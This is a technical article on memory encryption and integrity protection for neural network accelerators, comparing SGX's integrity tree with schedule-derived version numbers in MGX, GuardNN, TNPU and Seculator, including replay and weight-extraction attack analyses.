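# Memory encryption and integrity protection based on the predictable dataflow of neural network accelerators

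## What off-chip memory protection must do, and why the general method is slow

A neural network accelerator is a processor, or a block inside a larger chip, that does little besides the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Its own fast memory is usually far too small for a whole network, so the rest is kept in off-chip memory, which is ordinary DRAM on the same board. Anyone with physical access to the machine can read and change what is stored there. To protect this data, the chip encrypts what it sends out (memory encryption) and checks that what comes back has not been changed (integrity protection). This protection is one part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated mode of execution that keeps a user's program and data out of reach of the operating system and, in some designs, of people with physical access. According to *TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, the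 things at risk are the results (which a self-driving car acts on, for example), the private inputs and outputs, and the trained parameters, which are valuable property.

The general method of protection comes from ordinary processors. It attaches a version number (VN) and a short checksum to every 64 bytes of memory, and it protects the version numbers with a tree of further counters. This works for any program, but it is slow on an accelerator because the version numbers, checksums and counters travel over the same memory bus as the data. *MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of that extra traffic by computing the version numbers from the network's schedule, and several other designs take a similar approach.

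### What a neural network keeps in DRAM

A neural network is a sequence of layers, sometimes with branches. Each layer combines an array of numbers with an array of weights to produce a new array. All of these arrays are called tensors, and one that a layer writes for later layers to read is a feature map. During inference, when the network answers a query, the weights never change and the feature maps appear one layer after another. Training adds a backward pass, so the accelerator has to keep the feature maps from the forward pass, read them again in reverse order to compute gradients, and then update the weights. This moves much more data than inference does.

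A layer's tensors are often too large for the on-chip memory, so software splits them into tiles small enough to fit. The accelerator moves each tile in, computes on it and moves the result out. It can fetch the next tile while it computes on the current one.

Tiling can make an accelerator write the same output tile to DRAM more than once. In an example from Hua and colleagues, the accelerator multiplies a matrix A, cut into two tiles, by a matrix B, cut into four. It first computes A1·B1 and A1·B2 and writes both to DRAM as partial sums. Later it reads them back, adds A2·B3 and A2·B4, and writes the finished tiles to the same addresses.

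The memory layout and the order of operations don't depend on the values in the tensors, so a compiler sets both before the network runs. A control processor, which is a small processor on the accelerator, then executes the compiled network and issues the memory operations. The general method doesn't use a schedule fixed in advance, and general-purpose processors don't have one.

### The attacker and the three goals

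*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) gives the most explicit account of the attacker. It describes the hardware behind Intel's first Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that runs selected code in an isolated "enclave". Gueron trusts only the inside of the processor. The attacker controls all software outside the enclave and can read or modify the DRAM. Gueron models the DRAM as a series of snapshots, each differing from the last in a single 64-byte line, and assumes the attacker can record the whole series. A passive attacker studies the recording for secrets. An active attacker overwrites memory, and may do so with pieces of an earlier snapshot, which is called replay.

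The equipment for this can be inexpensive. An interposer is a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used parts costing $159 to build one that interferes with memory writes.

Against this attacker, protection has three goals:

- **Confidentiality:** the contents of DRAM reveal nothing about the data.
- **Integrity:** the chip detects any change that it did not make itself.
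- **Freshness:** a read returns the most recent write to that address.

Freshness is the easiest of these to overlook, because the attacker forges nothing and only replays genuine data that is out of date. In Gueron's example, an attacker records the memory image of a malicious enclave, waits until a legitimate one has loaded, and replaces its image with the old one. The processor then runs the malicious code while attesting to the legitimate program. On an accelerator, the equivalent attack would restore last month's weights or feed a layer the feature map of an earlier input.

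Encryption leaves the pattern of memory accesses visible. Gueron's engine does not hide which addresses the processor writes or when, and Hua and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also treat such side channels as out of scope. This matters for neural networks because the trace of addresses can reveal a model's architecture.

### One write and one read in counter mode

The general method encrypts with AES-CTR, the counter mode of the standard AES cipher. Let U be the data, V the ciphertext, K a secret key, and || the joining of two bit strings. Then:

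```
V   = U XOR AES_K(address || VN)
MAC = H_K(V || address || VN)
```

The second line gives the message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum. H is a keyed hash function, and in practice its key is separate from the encryption key.

On a write, the engine first adds one to the version number of the address. It runs AES on the address and the new number, which yields a string of pseudorandom bits, the pad. It XORs the data with the pad, computes the MAC over the result, and sends ciphertext, MAC and version number to DRAM. (AES works on 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte line takes four pads. Gueron's engine adds a two-bit position number to the input to keep the four distinct.)

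On a read, the engine first needs the version number, from which it can compute the pad while the data is still on its way from DRAM. When the ciphertext arrives, a single XOR recovers the data. The engine also recomputes the MAC and compares it with the stored one. Designers like counter mode because the slow part of AES can run during the wait for memory.

The scheme fails if a pad ever repeats. Take four bits of data, written twice to one address with the same pad, 1100:

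```
first write:   0110 XOR 1100 = 1010
second write:  0101 XOR 1100 = 1001
```

The attacker sees only 1010 and 1001. Their XOR is 0011, which is also the XOR of the two plaintexts because the pad cancels out. Where one plaintext is zero, this XOR reveals the other. Every write to an address therefore needs a new version number. Different addresses can share a number because the pad also depends on the address. When the numbers run out, the engine has to change the key. This is unlikely with Intel's 56-bit numbers, since Gueron calculates that exhausting one would take about eight years of continuous writing.

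Counter mode also does not protect against tampering. Wang, Kotra and colleagues point out in *Counter-light Memory Encryption* that flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. Someone who knows the memory layout could therefore reverse the sign of a chosen weight without knowing the key or the weight. The MAC detects such changes. In Gueron's engine, a mismatch locks the memory controller until a reboot, which also replaces the keys. A guess at a 56-bit MAC succeeds once in 2^56 attempts, so at one attempt per millisecond a forgery takes about two million years on average.

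The MAC alone still does not stop replay. Suppose an address holds these values on two successive days:

```
Monday:   V1, VN = 7, MAC1 = H_K(V1 || address || 7)
Tuesday:  V2, VN = 8, MAC2 = H_K(V2 || address || 8)
```

On Wednesday the attacker puts back all three of Monday's values. The chip reads V1 and 7, recomputes the MAC, gets MAC1, and accepts. The matching MAC shows that the chip once wrote this combination, but not whether it has written anything since.

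If the chip had obtained the number 8 from somewhere the attacker cannot reach, it would have computed H_K(V1 || address || 8), which does not match MAC1, and the replay would have failed. Freshness therefore depends entirely on the version numbers, which need not be secret but must be current. Confidentiality also depends on them, because after Wednesday's rollback the next write would use the number 8 again and reuse Tuesday's pad.

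### The integrity tree in Intel's first SGX

Storing version numbers on the chip is the simplest way to keep them safe, but there are too many to fit. An integrity tree stores them in DRAM instead and uses a small amount of on-chip storage to verify that they are current.

Intel's engine packs eight 56-bit version numbers into one 64-byte line, which leaves room for a 56-bit MAC over all eight. That MAC takes a further counter as an input, one that goes up whenever the line changes. Eight of these counters fill a line at the next level, with a MAC and a counter of their own, and so on upward. Each level is an eighth the size of the one below. The sizes here come from Gueron (2016), in *Memory Encryption Engine*, a talk on the same design:

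| Level | Contents | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data | ciphertext | 96 MB | DRAM |
| Data MACs | one for each data line | 12 MB | DRAM |
| Version numbers | one for each data line | 12 MB | DRAM |
| Counters, level 0 | one for each line of version numbers | 1.5 MB | DRAM |
| Counters, level 1 | one for each level 0 line | 192 KB | DRAM |
| Counters, level 2 | one for each level 1 line | 24 KB | DRAM |
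| Counters, level 3 (root) | one for each level 2 line | 3 KB | on the chip |

To read one line of data with full checking, the engine fetches the data, its MAC and its version number. It checks the line of version numbers against a level 0 counter, the level 0 line against a level 1 counter, the level 1 line against a level 2 counter, and the level 2 line against the root. In total, it fetches six lines from DRAM, only one of which is the requested data.

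Suppose the attacker replays Monday's values again. The old data, MAC and version number are consistent with each other, but the MAC over the old line of version numbers was computed with an old level 0 counter, so it doesn't match the current one. If the attacker also restores the old level 0 line, the mismatch moves up to level 1. Restoring each further level moves it up again, until it reaches a counter inside the processor, which the attacker can't overwrite.

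Writes take more work than reads. The engine must verify the old contents of each line it is about to change, then increment a counter on every level and recompute the MACs along the path. Gueron calls the verification crucial. Eight version numbers share a MAC, so if an attacker has rolled back one of them and the engine updates another without checking the line first, the engine computes a valid new MAC over the stale number.

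A cache reduces this overhead. The engine keeps recently used version numbers and tree counters on the chip, where the attacker cannot alter them, and stops climbing the tree at the first one it finds there. If the version number itself is in the cache, a read takes two lines from DRAM, the data and its MAC, instead of six. The resulting slowdown is reasonable for a processor running ordinary software. On a processor benchmark that plays Go, Gueron measured an average slowdown of 5.5% over ten inputs, with a range from 2.2% to 14%.

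### The storage bill

A 56-bit (7-byte) version number for every 64 bytes of data adds 10.9% to memory use, the 11% that Hua and colleagues quote for SGX. An 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes adds another 12.5%. Together they add more than 23%, not counting any integrity tree. In Intel's layout, which rounds sizes up for alignment, the protected region occupies 128 MB, of which programs can use 96 MB.

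"Split counters" store version numbers in much less space by fitting many more of them into each line. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version numbers and tree in such designs take up 1.6% to 3.2% of memory. The MACs need additional space. Whenever a version number is missing from the cache, the engine still has to fetch it from DRAM and check it.

The tree also gets taller as memory grows. Intel's version protects 96 MB, while Hua and colleagues simulate accelerators with 16 GB of protected memory. With eight branches per node and an 8 KB root, 16 GB needs two more levels in DRAM than Intel's layout has, so an uncached read would fetch eight lines.

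### Why streaming defeats the caches

Caches work when a program soon reuses the data it has just accessed. An accelerator mostly does not do this, because it streams through a tensor from end to end and accesses a lot of other data before a later layer reads a feature map back.

Hua and colleagues give their version of the general method a 32 KB cache for version numbers and MACs, which they consider reasonably large. But a 1 MB feature map has 128 KB of version number lines and another 128 KB of MACs, together eight times what the cache holds. The cache evicts the first entries long before the accelerator finishes writing the map, so the next layer has to fetch them all again. Hua and colleagues note that a bigger cache helps only if it is large enough to keep entries from one layer until the next.

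Caching still benefits from spatial locality. One line of version numbers covers eight adjacent lines of data, so a sequential read does not have to go through every level of the tree for each line. If the chip uses each metadata line for the eight adjacent lines it covers and then discards it, it reads about 27% more data: an eighth for the MACs, an eighth for the version numbers, and a little more for the tree. A stream of writes adds roughly twice as much extra traffic, because the cache first fetches each metadata line and later writes it back.

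Simulations by Hua and colleagues give results in this range. The general method adds 36.1% to memory traffic for inference and 40.4% for training, averaged over well-known networks for image classification, language and recommendation. The increase is larger for training because it accesses more data and evicts cache entries more often. Version numbers can cause far more of the extra traffic than MACs because only version numbers need a tree. The largest increase in inference is 55%, for a recommendation model. It makes small accesses to large tables, so it also loses some of the benefit of spatial locality.

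Extra traffic slows a well-balanced accelerator because it has just enough memory bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, with little to spare for bookkeeping. Fetching tiles in advance can hide a delay, but it does not add bandwidth. In the same simulations, the general method slowed a large accelerator, which Hua and colleagues modeled on Google's first TPU, by a factor of 1.24 compared with no protection. It slowed a small accelerator of the kind found in phones by a factor of 1.32.

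Lee and colleagues also found the general method slow. They simulated 14 workloads on accelerators that share a chip and its DRAM with an ordinary processor. The general method used the more compact counters, 64 to a line, and two small caches, 4 KB for version numbers and 4 KB for the tree. The average slowdown was 21.1% on a small accelerator and 17.3% on a large one, and the worst workload took 63.2% longer. For most workloads the version-number cache missed rarely, since one line of 64 counters covers a long stretch of a tensor. The misses still slowed the accelerator, because each one can require checks at several levels of the tree.

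Both sets of figures come from simulators and depend on the chosen cache sizes and bandwidths, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. Two groups with different accelerators and different integrity trees both found an overhead of around a fifth or more, and that agreement is better evidence. This overhead is several times what Gueron measured for the Go program.

### How server versions of SGX gave up the tree

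Intel had the same problem with ordinary processors. The tree's overhead limited the original SGX to enclaves of 128 to 256 MB, according to *SecScale* (2024), but cloud customers wanted to put whole applications inside. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to extend the protected memory while keeping the tree. Adding on-chip storage for the root extends it only in proportion to the storage added. Adding a level to the tree extends it eightfold, but also adds another access to a path that was already slowing programs down. Intel removed the tree instead, which allowed protected memory to grow to 512 GB per processor socket, by its own figures.

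The replacement is AES-XTS, which passes the data itself through the cipher and mixes in the address. It uses no pad or version number, so there is nothing extra to fetch. The cipher can start only after the data arrives, and Wang and colleagues measured a delay of 10 nanoseconds per access on one Intel server processor. This delay should matter little for an accelerator that fetches whole tiles ahead of time.

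The server version of SGX is less secure than the original. With AES-XTS, the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker who watches an address for long enough can build a dictionary of its contents, 16 bytes at a time, so the encryption protects confidentiality only against an attacker who sees each ciphertext once. Because there are no version numbers, the chip also cannot tell old data from new. Johnson and colleagues' comparison of the two designs lists integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks as "Yes" for the original SGX and "No" for the server version.

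Later Intel processors can add a 28- or 29-bit MAC to each line of memory. The MAC covers the ciphertext and the address but not a version number, so an old line replayed with its old MAC still passes the check. Intel (2026) states that memory is not protected against physical replay attacks, with or without this option.

This gap looked theoretical for some years, until several research groups used interposers in 2025 to extract secrets from server TEEs. Intel (2025) replied that such attacks are outside the scope of AES-XTS memory encryption and that it would not issue a vulnerability notice. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks to the repeating ciphertexts, notes that the discontinued client SGX had resisted attacks of this class, and does not expect a hardware fix soon. An interposer from De Meulemeester and colleagues (September 2026) attacks freshness directly. It drops selected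 writes, so the processor continues with the old contents, which still decrypt correctly. Intel's current server TEEs and AMD's SEV-SNP are both vulnerable. An accelerator in such a server therefore cannot rely on the host's memory encryption for freshness.

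## Deciding which parts to trust and who supplies the version numbers

An accelerator that computes its version numbers does not have to store them in DRAM or protect them with an integrity tree. But the user still has to trust whatever computes them, because freshness and confidentiality both depend on the numbers. Designers have given this job to a program on the accelerator, a CPU enclave or a hardware circuit, though GuardNN leaves part of it to an untrusted host computer.

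### Where the numbers come from

In MGX, the neural network is compiled into a program that the control processor runs from on-chip memory. The program passes a version number to the encryption engine with each memory operation. Through remote attestation, the accelerator signs a hash of this program with a private key that the manufacturer embedded in the chip, so the user can verify which program is running. The user also has to trust the compiler, because the signature does not show that the program is correct. If a compiler bug made the program write to one address twice with the same version number, the encryption pad would repeat.

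In a 2020 version of MGX, Hua and colleagues trusted only the accelerator and treated the host as hostile. The 2022 version also trusts an enclave on the host CPU. The enclave prepares the inputs and forwards them, with the compiled program, over a secure channel.

TNPU, by Lee and colleagues, is meant for accelerators that share a chip with the CPU. It keeps the version numbers in a table that belongs to the application, which runs in a CPU enclave. Code that the compiler inserts into the application sends the version number with every command that moves a tile in or out. A second enclave holds the accelerator's driver, and the operating system can only send it requests. The CPU's attestation covers both enclaves.

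TNPU still depends on a small integrity tree. It stores its table of version numbers in a 128 MB region of DRAM that the CPU protects with this tree, as Intel's original SGX did. On a server CPU whose only memory protection is AES-XTS, an attacker could roll back the table and the tensors together, and every check would still pass.

*Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) generates the version numbers with a small circuit inside the accelerator. The CPU sends the circuit three values that describe the pattern of a layer's writes. Shrivastava and Sarangi trust the CPU hardware but treat the operating system as a possible attacker, and they make running the scheduling software in a TEE optional. A reviewer should ask which software chooses the three values, because a wrong pattern could make version numbers repeat.

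*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) uses counters on the accelerator to generate version numbers for writes. For reads, it accepts version numbers from the untrusted host.

| Design | Source of version numbers | What the user trusts besides the accelerator | Possible attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (2022) | compiled network on the control processor | the compiled network and its compiler, a CPU enclave | other host software, anyone with access to DRAM |
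| TNPU | application in a CPU enclave | the CPU, the application and its compiler, the driver enclave | operating system, hypervisor, anyone with access to DRAM |
| Seculator | circuit in the accelerator, set up by the CPU | the CPU and the software that chooses the write pattern | operating system, hypervisor, anyone with access to DRAM |
| GuardNN | on-chip counters for writes, the host for reads | nothing on the host | the whole host, anyone with access to DRAM |

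GuardNN needs no TEE on the host and generates the version numbers for writes itself. In a later comparison, Shrivastava and Sarangi incorrectly describe its scheduler as running on a CPU with a TEE and generating all the version numbers.

The best choice depends partly on the hardware. When the CPU and accelerator share a chip, trusting the CPU means trusting its enclave software too, but not a second manufacturer. With a separate accelerator card, the user would have to trust two chips, possibly from different vendors, and the channel between them.

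Some designs also trust the accelerator's memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), confidential computing on today's accelerators protects their high-bandwidth memory with access controls and does not encrypt its contents at runtime. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) does much the same on a Huawei accelerator, decrypting the model and the data only after cutting off the host's access to the memory. This approach needs no version numbers, but it protects the data only if nobody can tap or alter the memory directly.

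Memory encryption does not protect data inside the chip. Feng, Feng and colleagues point out in *sNPU* that the accelerator's on-chip memory holds plaintext, which another task on the same accelerator may be able to read. They cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability of this kind that affected Apple, AMD and Qualcomm hardware. Their design isolates tasks from each other and trusts neither the driver nor the compiler, which they consider fragile, but it does not defend against physical attacks on DRAM. An accelerator shared by several users needs both memory encryption and task isolation.

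### Public numbers that nobody may alter

An attacker who knows a network's schedule can work out its version numbers, but can't compute a pad without the key. Hua and colleagues therefore allow the version numbers to be public and require only that no attacker can change them.

Changing a version number affects writes and reads differently. An attacker who can choose the version number for a write can make the accelerator reuse a number at the same address, which repeats the encryption pad and breaks confidentiality.

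If the attacker can choose the version numbers for reads but not for writes, supplying a wrong number makes the accelerator compute a pad that does not match the stored data, and decryption yields noise. The attacker can also restore old data and supply its old number, so that the accelerator reads a stale value. Both attacks make the computation go wrong, but neither makes the accelerator encrypt with the same pad twice.

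TNPU is an exception on the write side because it encrypts with AES-XTS and uses version numbers only in its MACs. Repeating a version number in TNPU therefore weakens freshness but cannot repeat a pad.

In GuardNN, the accelerator controls the version numbers for writes, because reusing one could repeat an encryption pad. The host supplies the version numbers for reads.

### GuardNN's threat model

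A GuardNN system has a remote user, a host CPU and an accelerator. The host runs the machine learning software, schedules operations and relays messages between the user and the accelerator. Hua and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the host completely and can read and change DRAM. The user trusts the accelerator and its manufacturer, which gives each chip a private key and a certificate for the matching public key.

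GuardNN aims to hide the inputs, training data, weights, intermediate results and predictions, but treats the network's structure as public. Attacks that measure power consumption or electromagnetic emissions are out of scope, and a hostile host can always refuse to run anything.

The argument for leaving the host out of the trusted parts is that its software is large and complicated, while the accelerator's interface is small. Google's first TPU, for instance, has about a dozen instructions, five of them important. It is easier to make a dozen instructions safe to run in any order than to protect a whole software stack.

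### A session from start to finish

GuardNN adds a few instructions to those the accelerator already has. A session runs as follows:

1. `GetPK` returns the accelerator's public key and certificate, so the user can check that the chip is genuine.
2. `InitSession` runs a key exchange. The user and the accelerator each create a temporary key pair, and the accelerator signs its temporary public key with its permanent private key. Both sides then derive the same session key, which the host cannot compute from the messages it carries. The accelerator clears all data, keys and hashes from earlier sessions, generates a random memory encryption key and sets its counters to zero.
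3. The user sends the network's structure in plaintext and the weights encrypted with the session key. The host places the weights in DRAM and calls `SetWeight`. The accelerator decrypts them, encrypts them again with the memory key and stores them.
4. `SetInput` imports an input in the same way.
5. For each layer, the host calls `SetReadCTR` to give the read number for a range of addresses, and then `Forward`, an existing instruction that computes the layer.
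6. `ExportOutput` decrypts the result from DRAM and encrypts it with the session key for the user.
7. `SignOutput` produces a signature with which the user can check the computation.

Resetting the counters to zero is safe because the memory key changes at the same time. The same version numbers recur in every session, but they produce different pads under the new key.

The user chooses at the start whether to add integrity protection to encryption. With integrity protection on, the accelerator also stores and checks MACs and keeps the hashes that `SignOutput` needs.

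Inputs often need preparation, such as scaling or cropping an image. In MGX the CPU enclave does this, but GuardNN's host must never have access to plaintext images. In GuardNN, the user can prepare the image before sending it, or the accelerator can carry out most standard steps as matrix multiplications.

### The counters

The accelerator keeps three counters in on-chip registers. `CTR_IN` counts inputs, `CTR_FW` counts the feature maps written for the current input, and `CTR_W` counts updates to the weights. The host supplies a fourth value, `CTR_FR`, for reading features. In simplified form, Hua and colleagues build the version numbers like this:

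```
SetInput:  CTR_IN = CTR_IN + 1;  CTR_FW = 0
           write input     with VN = 0 || CTR_IN || CTR_FW
           CTR_FW = CTR_FW + 1

Forward:   read weights    with VN = 1 || CTR_W
           read features   with VN = 0 || CTR_IN || CTR_FR
           write features  with VN = 0 || CTR_IN || CTR_FW
           CTR_FW = CTR_FW + 1
```

The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes features from weights, so the two never get the same version number, even if they occupy the same address at different times.

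When a three-layer network processes the second input of a session, the accelerator writes the input with the pair (2, 0) and the three layers' outputs with (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3). To run layer 2, the host sets the read counter to 1. If layer 3 uses the outputs of both earlier layers, the host sets the counter to 1 for the addresses of layer 1's output and 2 for those of layer 2's. The accelerator does not need information about how the layers connect, and the compiler on the host can rearrange the work freely.

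Training uses the same counters. `CTR_IN` increases with every training iteration, even without a new input, and `CTR_W` increases with every weight update.

Within a session, no instruction lowers a counter except by resetting `CTR_FW`, and that reset always comes with an increase in `CTR_IN`. If a counter overflows, the accelerator stalls until the user starts a new session. `CTR_IN` has 53 bits, enough for 280,000 years at 1,000 inputs per second. That leaves at most ten bits of the 64-bit version number for `CTR_FW`, or 1,024 feature writes per input, which a schedule with many partial results could use up.

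Hua and colleagues conclude that no instruction can make the accelerator reuse a pad, because the counters keep rising. This also requires some control over addresses, since the hostile host chooses each instruction's operands. If the host could make a single `Forward` write to one address twice, both writes would use the same version number. Similarly, gradients in training use the version number of the corresponding feature map, which is safe only while the two are stored at different addresses. A reviewer should therefore check that the hardware rejects overlapping addresses rather than relying on the host to avoid them.

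### What the signature covers

With integrity protection on, the accelerator hashes the weights and inputs as it imports them. It also keeps a running hash of every instruction it executes, including the operands. `SignOutput` signs these hashes and the hash of the output with the chip's private key. The user can then confirm that this accelerator produced this output by running the right sequence of instructions on the right weights and inputs.

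GuardNN can do without a trusted host because it hashes the instructions it receives and their operands. The host may send any instructions, but a wrong sequence changes the hash. The operands include the read counters, which a hostile host might otherwise set to match replayed data.

The user needs something to compare the hash with. The host's software normally decides how to split and order the work, so the user must compile the network in the same way or obtain the list of instructions and inspect it. GuardNN therefore moves some of the complexity from the trusted hardware to whoever verifies the signature.

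The signature also comes after the computation, so it lets the user reject a wrong result but does not stop the accelerator from executing a wrong sequence.

### Confidentiality without integrity checks

A CPU enclave needs integrity protection even if its owner cares only about secrecy. The program inside may send data out in plaintext, for example to show a result on a screen. An attacker who can alter the program or its data may get it to send out a secret instead.

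Hua and colleagues argue that GuardNN does not have this problem. Every instruction encrypts the private data it outputs, using the memory key for data sent to DRAM and the session key for data sent to the user. An instruction's running time and the addresses it accesses do not depend on the values it processes. Pads do not repeat, because the accelerator numbers its own writes. The host therefore sees only ciphertext and an access pattern it could have predicted, whatever instructions it issues and however it alters the DRAM.

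If the host flips bits in the encrypted weights, the accelerator decrypts wrong weights, computes a wrong prediction and encrypts it for the user. The host cannot read the prediction, so it learns nothing about the weights. A wrong read counter has the same effect.

The argument holds only for accelerators whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on the data. Dynamic pruning, which skips work when values are zero or unimportant, breaks this condition. The attacker must also have no other way to observe the results. A self-driving car acts on its network's output in public, so someone who tampers with the car's memory can watch how the car responds.

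Leaving out the MACs saves memory traffic, and GuardNN's hardware prototype implements only this mode, with an overhead of about 3%. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. *Tessera* (2026), a design for small devices that encrypts weights with AES-CTR and has no MACs, calls this omission a "security-critical gap" because a few flipped bits can cause targeted misclassification. A hospital that sends scans to a GuardNN accelerator in this mode keeps them private but cannot tell whether someone has tampered with the diagnosis.

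### When the model's owner does not trust the user

Hua and colleagues describe a single remote user who owns both the model and the input, and only that user can decrypt the output. In many real services, the model and the input belong to two different parties. Dhar and colleagues assume that the model's provider, the data's provider and the cloud company all distrust one another. They compare 13 earlier systems and credit only one, for Graphcore's accelerators, with supporting this arrangement. On a phone, the customer may also control the host. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) assumes that such customers may try to extract the weights.

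Suppose a company imports its weights into GuardNN under its own session key, and a customer who colludes with the host sends inputs and receives outputs under another. This setup extends the published GuardNN, which has only one session key. The attacks below follow from analysis of the published instruction set, and nobody has demonstrated them on a GuardNN chip.

`ExportOutput` cannot export the weights directly because it reads with a feature version number, which starts with 0, while the accelerator wrote the weights with a version number that starts with 1. The pads therefore differ, and the customer receives noise.

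Running one layer at a time works much better. The host calls `SetInput`, a single `Forward` and `ExportOutput`, and the customer picks inputs that isolate individual weights. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

```
W = |  3  -2 |
    | -1   4 |

input ( 1, 0):  W·x = ( 3, -1),  after ReLU (3, 0)
input (-1, 0):  W·x = (-3,  1),  after ReLU (0, 1)
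```

The first run reveals the 3 and the second reveals the -1, which together make up the first column of the weights. Two more runs give the second column. A layer with 4,096 inputs would take 8,192 runs, and the host can then move on to the next layer. Rounding in a low-precision accelerator might require more runs. The attack leaves the memory untouched, so MACs do not stop it.

If something else fixed the sequence of instructions, the attackers could alter the weights instead. Suppose a weight in the last layer is 83, or 01010011 in binary. Counter mode lets the host flip the bit worth 16 by flipping the matching bit of the ciphertext. That bit was 1, so the weight falls to 67. If it had been 0, the weight would have risen by 16. The customer runs the same input before and after the change. Feature values after ReLU are never negative, so the score falls if the bit was 1 and rises if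 it was 0. If the score stays the same, the feature was zero and the customer tries another input. Repeating this for each bit recovers the weight. The attack is harder in earlier layers, where later computation blurs the effect, or if the customer receives only a label. MACs stop it, provided the accelerator withholds the output after a mismatch.

Work on related systems supports the general point. *SONNI* (2025) describes a "Silver Platter" attack on a service that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A server colludes with the client by returning the encrypted model parameters instead of the encrypted result, and the client decrypts them. Dhar and colleagues warn that a malicious host can insert a task, such as a memory copy, to expose the data or the model.

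GuardNN's signature comes too late to help the company, because the customer already has the output by the time anyone can check it, and a colluding customer has no reason to report a wrong sequence of instructions. The company needs a check before the accelerator releases any result. Dhar and colleagues have the accelerator verify the model's tasks and program code before execution starts. An attested program on the control processor, as in MGX, could serve the same purpose if the company supplied its weights only after approving the program's hash. Either way, keeping the weights secret now requires integrity for both the instructions and the memory, as in a CPU enclave.

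## Computing version numbers from the layer schedule

A program that supplies version numbers must produce the right one for every read without storing it in DRAM. It can do this because the schedule determines how many times the accelerator has written each tensor by any point in the run. In MGX, this program is the kernel, which is the compiled network on the control processor.

### Two rules for the numbers

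In the 2020 version of MGX, Hua and colleagues set two requirements for any generator of version numbers:

- Uniqueness: no two writes to the same address use the same number.
- Matching: each read uses the number of the most recent write to that address.

Ordinary testing finds violations of the matching rule, because the data immediately decrypts to noise and the MAC check fails. A kernel that breaks the uniqueness rule by using the same version number for two writes passes these tests, since both writes decrypt properly, every MAC matches, and the predictions are correct. However, the two ciphertexts share a pad, and an attacker can restore the first write after the second. The chip will accept the old data because its version number matches the current one.

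Different addresses can share a version number, since the address is also an input to the pad and the MAC. An accelerator writes all parts of a feature map equally often because the same loop produces them, so one version number can cover the whole map. For a 1 MB map, the general method stores 16,384 version numbers, one for every 64 bytes.

Reads don't change version numbers, so they can happen in any order. For example, a recommendation model looks up table rows at random, but its tables need only one constant version number because inference never writes to them. Writes can also happen in any order, as long as each address receives only one write per version number.

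Hua and colleagues demonstrate this with a video decoder, which handles frames out of order. Each frame's version number combines its position in the video with a count of videos. The decoder processes frame 0, then frame 2, and then frame 1, which depends on the other two, so it reads them using the numbers 0 and 2. Frame 1 gets a lower number than frame 2 even though the decoder writes it later. The uniqueness rule allows this because the numbers only have to differ.

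MGX does not need an integrity tree to check that version numbers in DRAM are current, because it stores none there. An attacker can still restore old data with its old MAC, but the MAC check fails because the kernel supplies the current version number. The MACs can therefore stay in DRAM without a tree.

### A tiled matrix multiplication

Multiplying A (two tiles) by B (four tiles) shows how the kernel applies both rules. The kernel keeps one version number each for A, B and the result C, and all three start at n.

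| Step | Computation | Read of C | Write of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1 = A1·B1 | none | C1 with n+1 |
| 2 | C2 = A1·B2 | none | C2 with n+1 |
| 3 | C1 = C1 + A2·B3 | C1 with n+1 | C1 with n+2 |
| 4 | C2 = C2 + A2·B4 | C2 with n+1 | C2 with n+2 |

The kernel reads the tiles of A and B with version number n throughout because nothing writes to them. In step 1, it writes the first partial sum with n+1 because the memory assigned to C may have held earlier data written with n. Step 2 can use n+1 again because C2 has different addresses from C1.

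Step 3 reads the partial sum with version number n+1 and writes the finished tile to the same place with n+2, because reusing n+1 would repeat the encryption pad. Step 4 does the same for C2. The next layer then reads all of C with n+2.

After step 3, C1 is at n+2 but C2 is still at n+1. If the kernel had already incremented the version number for all of C, step 4 would read C2 with n+2 and the MAC check would fail. Hua and colleagues avoid this by incrementing the number once per round of the outer loop. A kernel can also keep separate numbers for C1 and C2.

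The version numbers depend on the schedule. With enough on-chip memory, the accelerator could add A1·B1 and A2·B3 first and write the finished C1 to DRAM only once, with version number n+1. The compiler therefore has to compute the version numbers from the final schedule. If a later optimization adds a write without adding an increment, it breaks the uniqueness rule.

### Convolutions and residual blocks

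A convolution layer may have to split its input x into t tiles and add each tile's contribution to the output y. If y does not fit on the chip, the accelerator writes it to DRAM t times. In slightly simplified form, the kernel from Hua and colleagues runs this loop:

```
VN[x] = n;  VN[y] = n
for i = 1 to t:
    read x_i with VN[x]
    if i > 1: read y with VN[y]
    y = y + w_i * x_i
    VN[y] = VN[y] + 1
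    write y with VN[y]
```

With t = 3, the accelerator writes y with version numbers n+1, n+2 and n+3. It reads y back with n+1 and n+2 during the layer, and the next layer reads it with n+3. The version number for x stays at n.

The same counting carries over from one layer to the next. Hua and colleagues use a residual block, a common group of layers in which the data also takes a shortcut past some of them. Their block has three convolutions and a layer that adds two tensors. If layer i writes its output t_i times, the final number of that output is:

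```
VN[x_i] = n + t_1 + t_2 + ... + t_i
```

Here n is the number of the block's input. Suppose the four layers write their outputs 2, 3, 1 and 1 times:

| Output | Numbers used for writes | Number for later reads |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | n+1, n+2 | n+2 |
| x2 | n+3, n+4, n+5 | n+5 |
| x3 | n+6 | n+6 |
| x4 | n+7 | n+7 |

If the last layer adds x3 to the block's input, it reads x3 with version number n+6 and the input with version number n. The input may have been in DRAM for a long time, but the schedule still determines its version number.

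Each layer continues from the highest version number so far, which makes it safe to reuse memory. For example, the compiler might place x3 where x1 was. The last write there used n+2, and x3 uses n+6. If each layer started again from n, x3 would use n+1 and repeat the pad of x1's first write.

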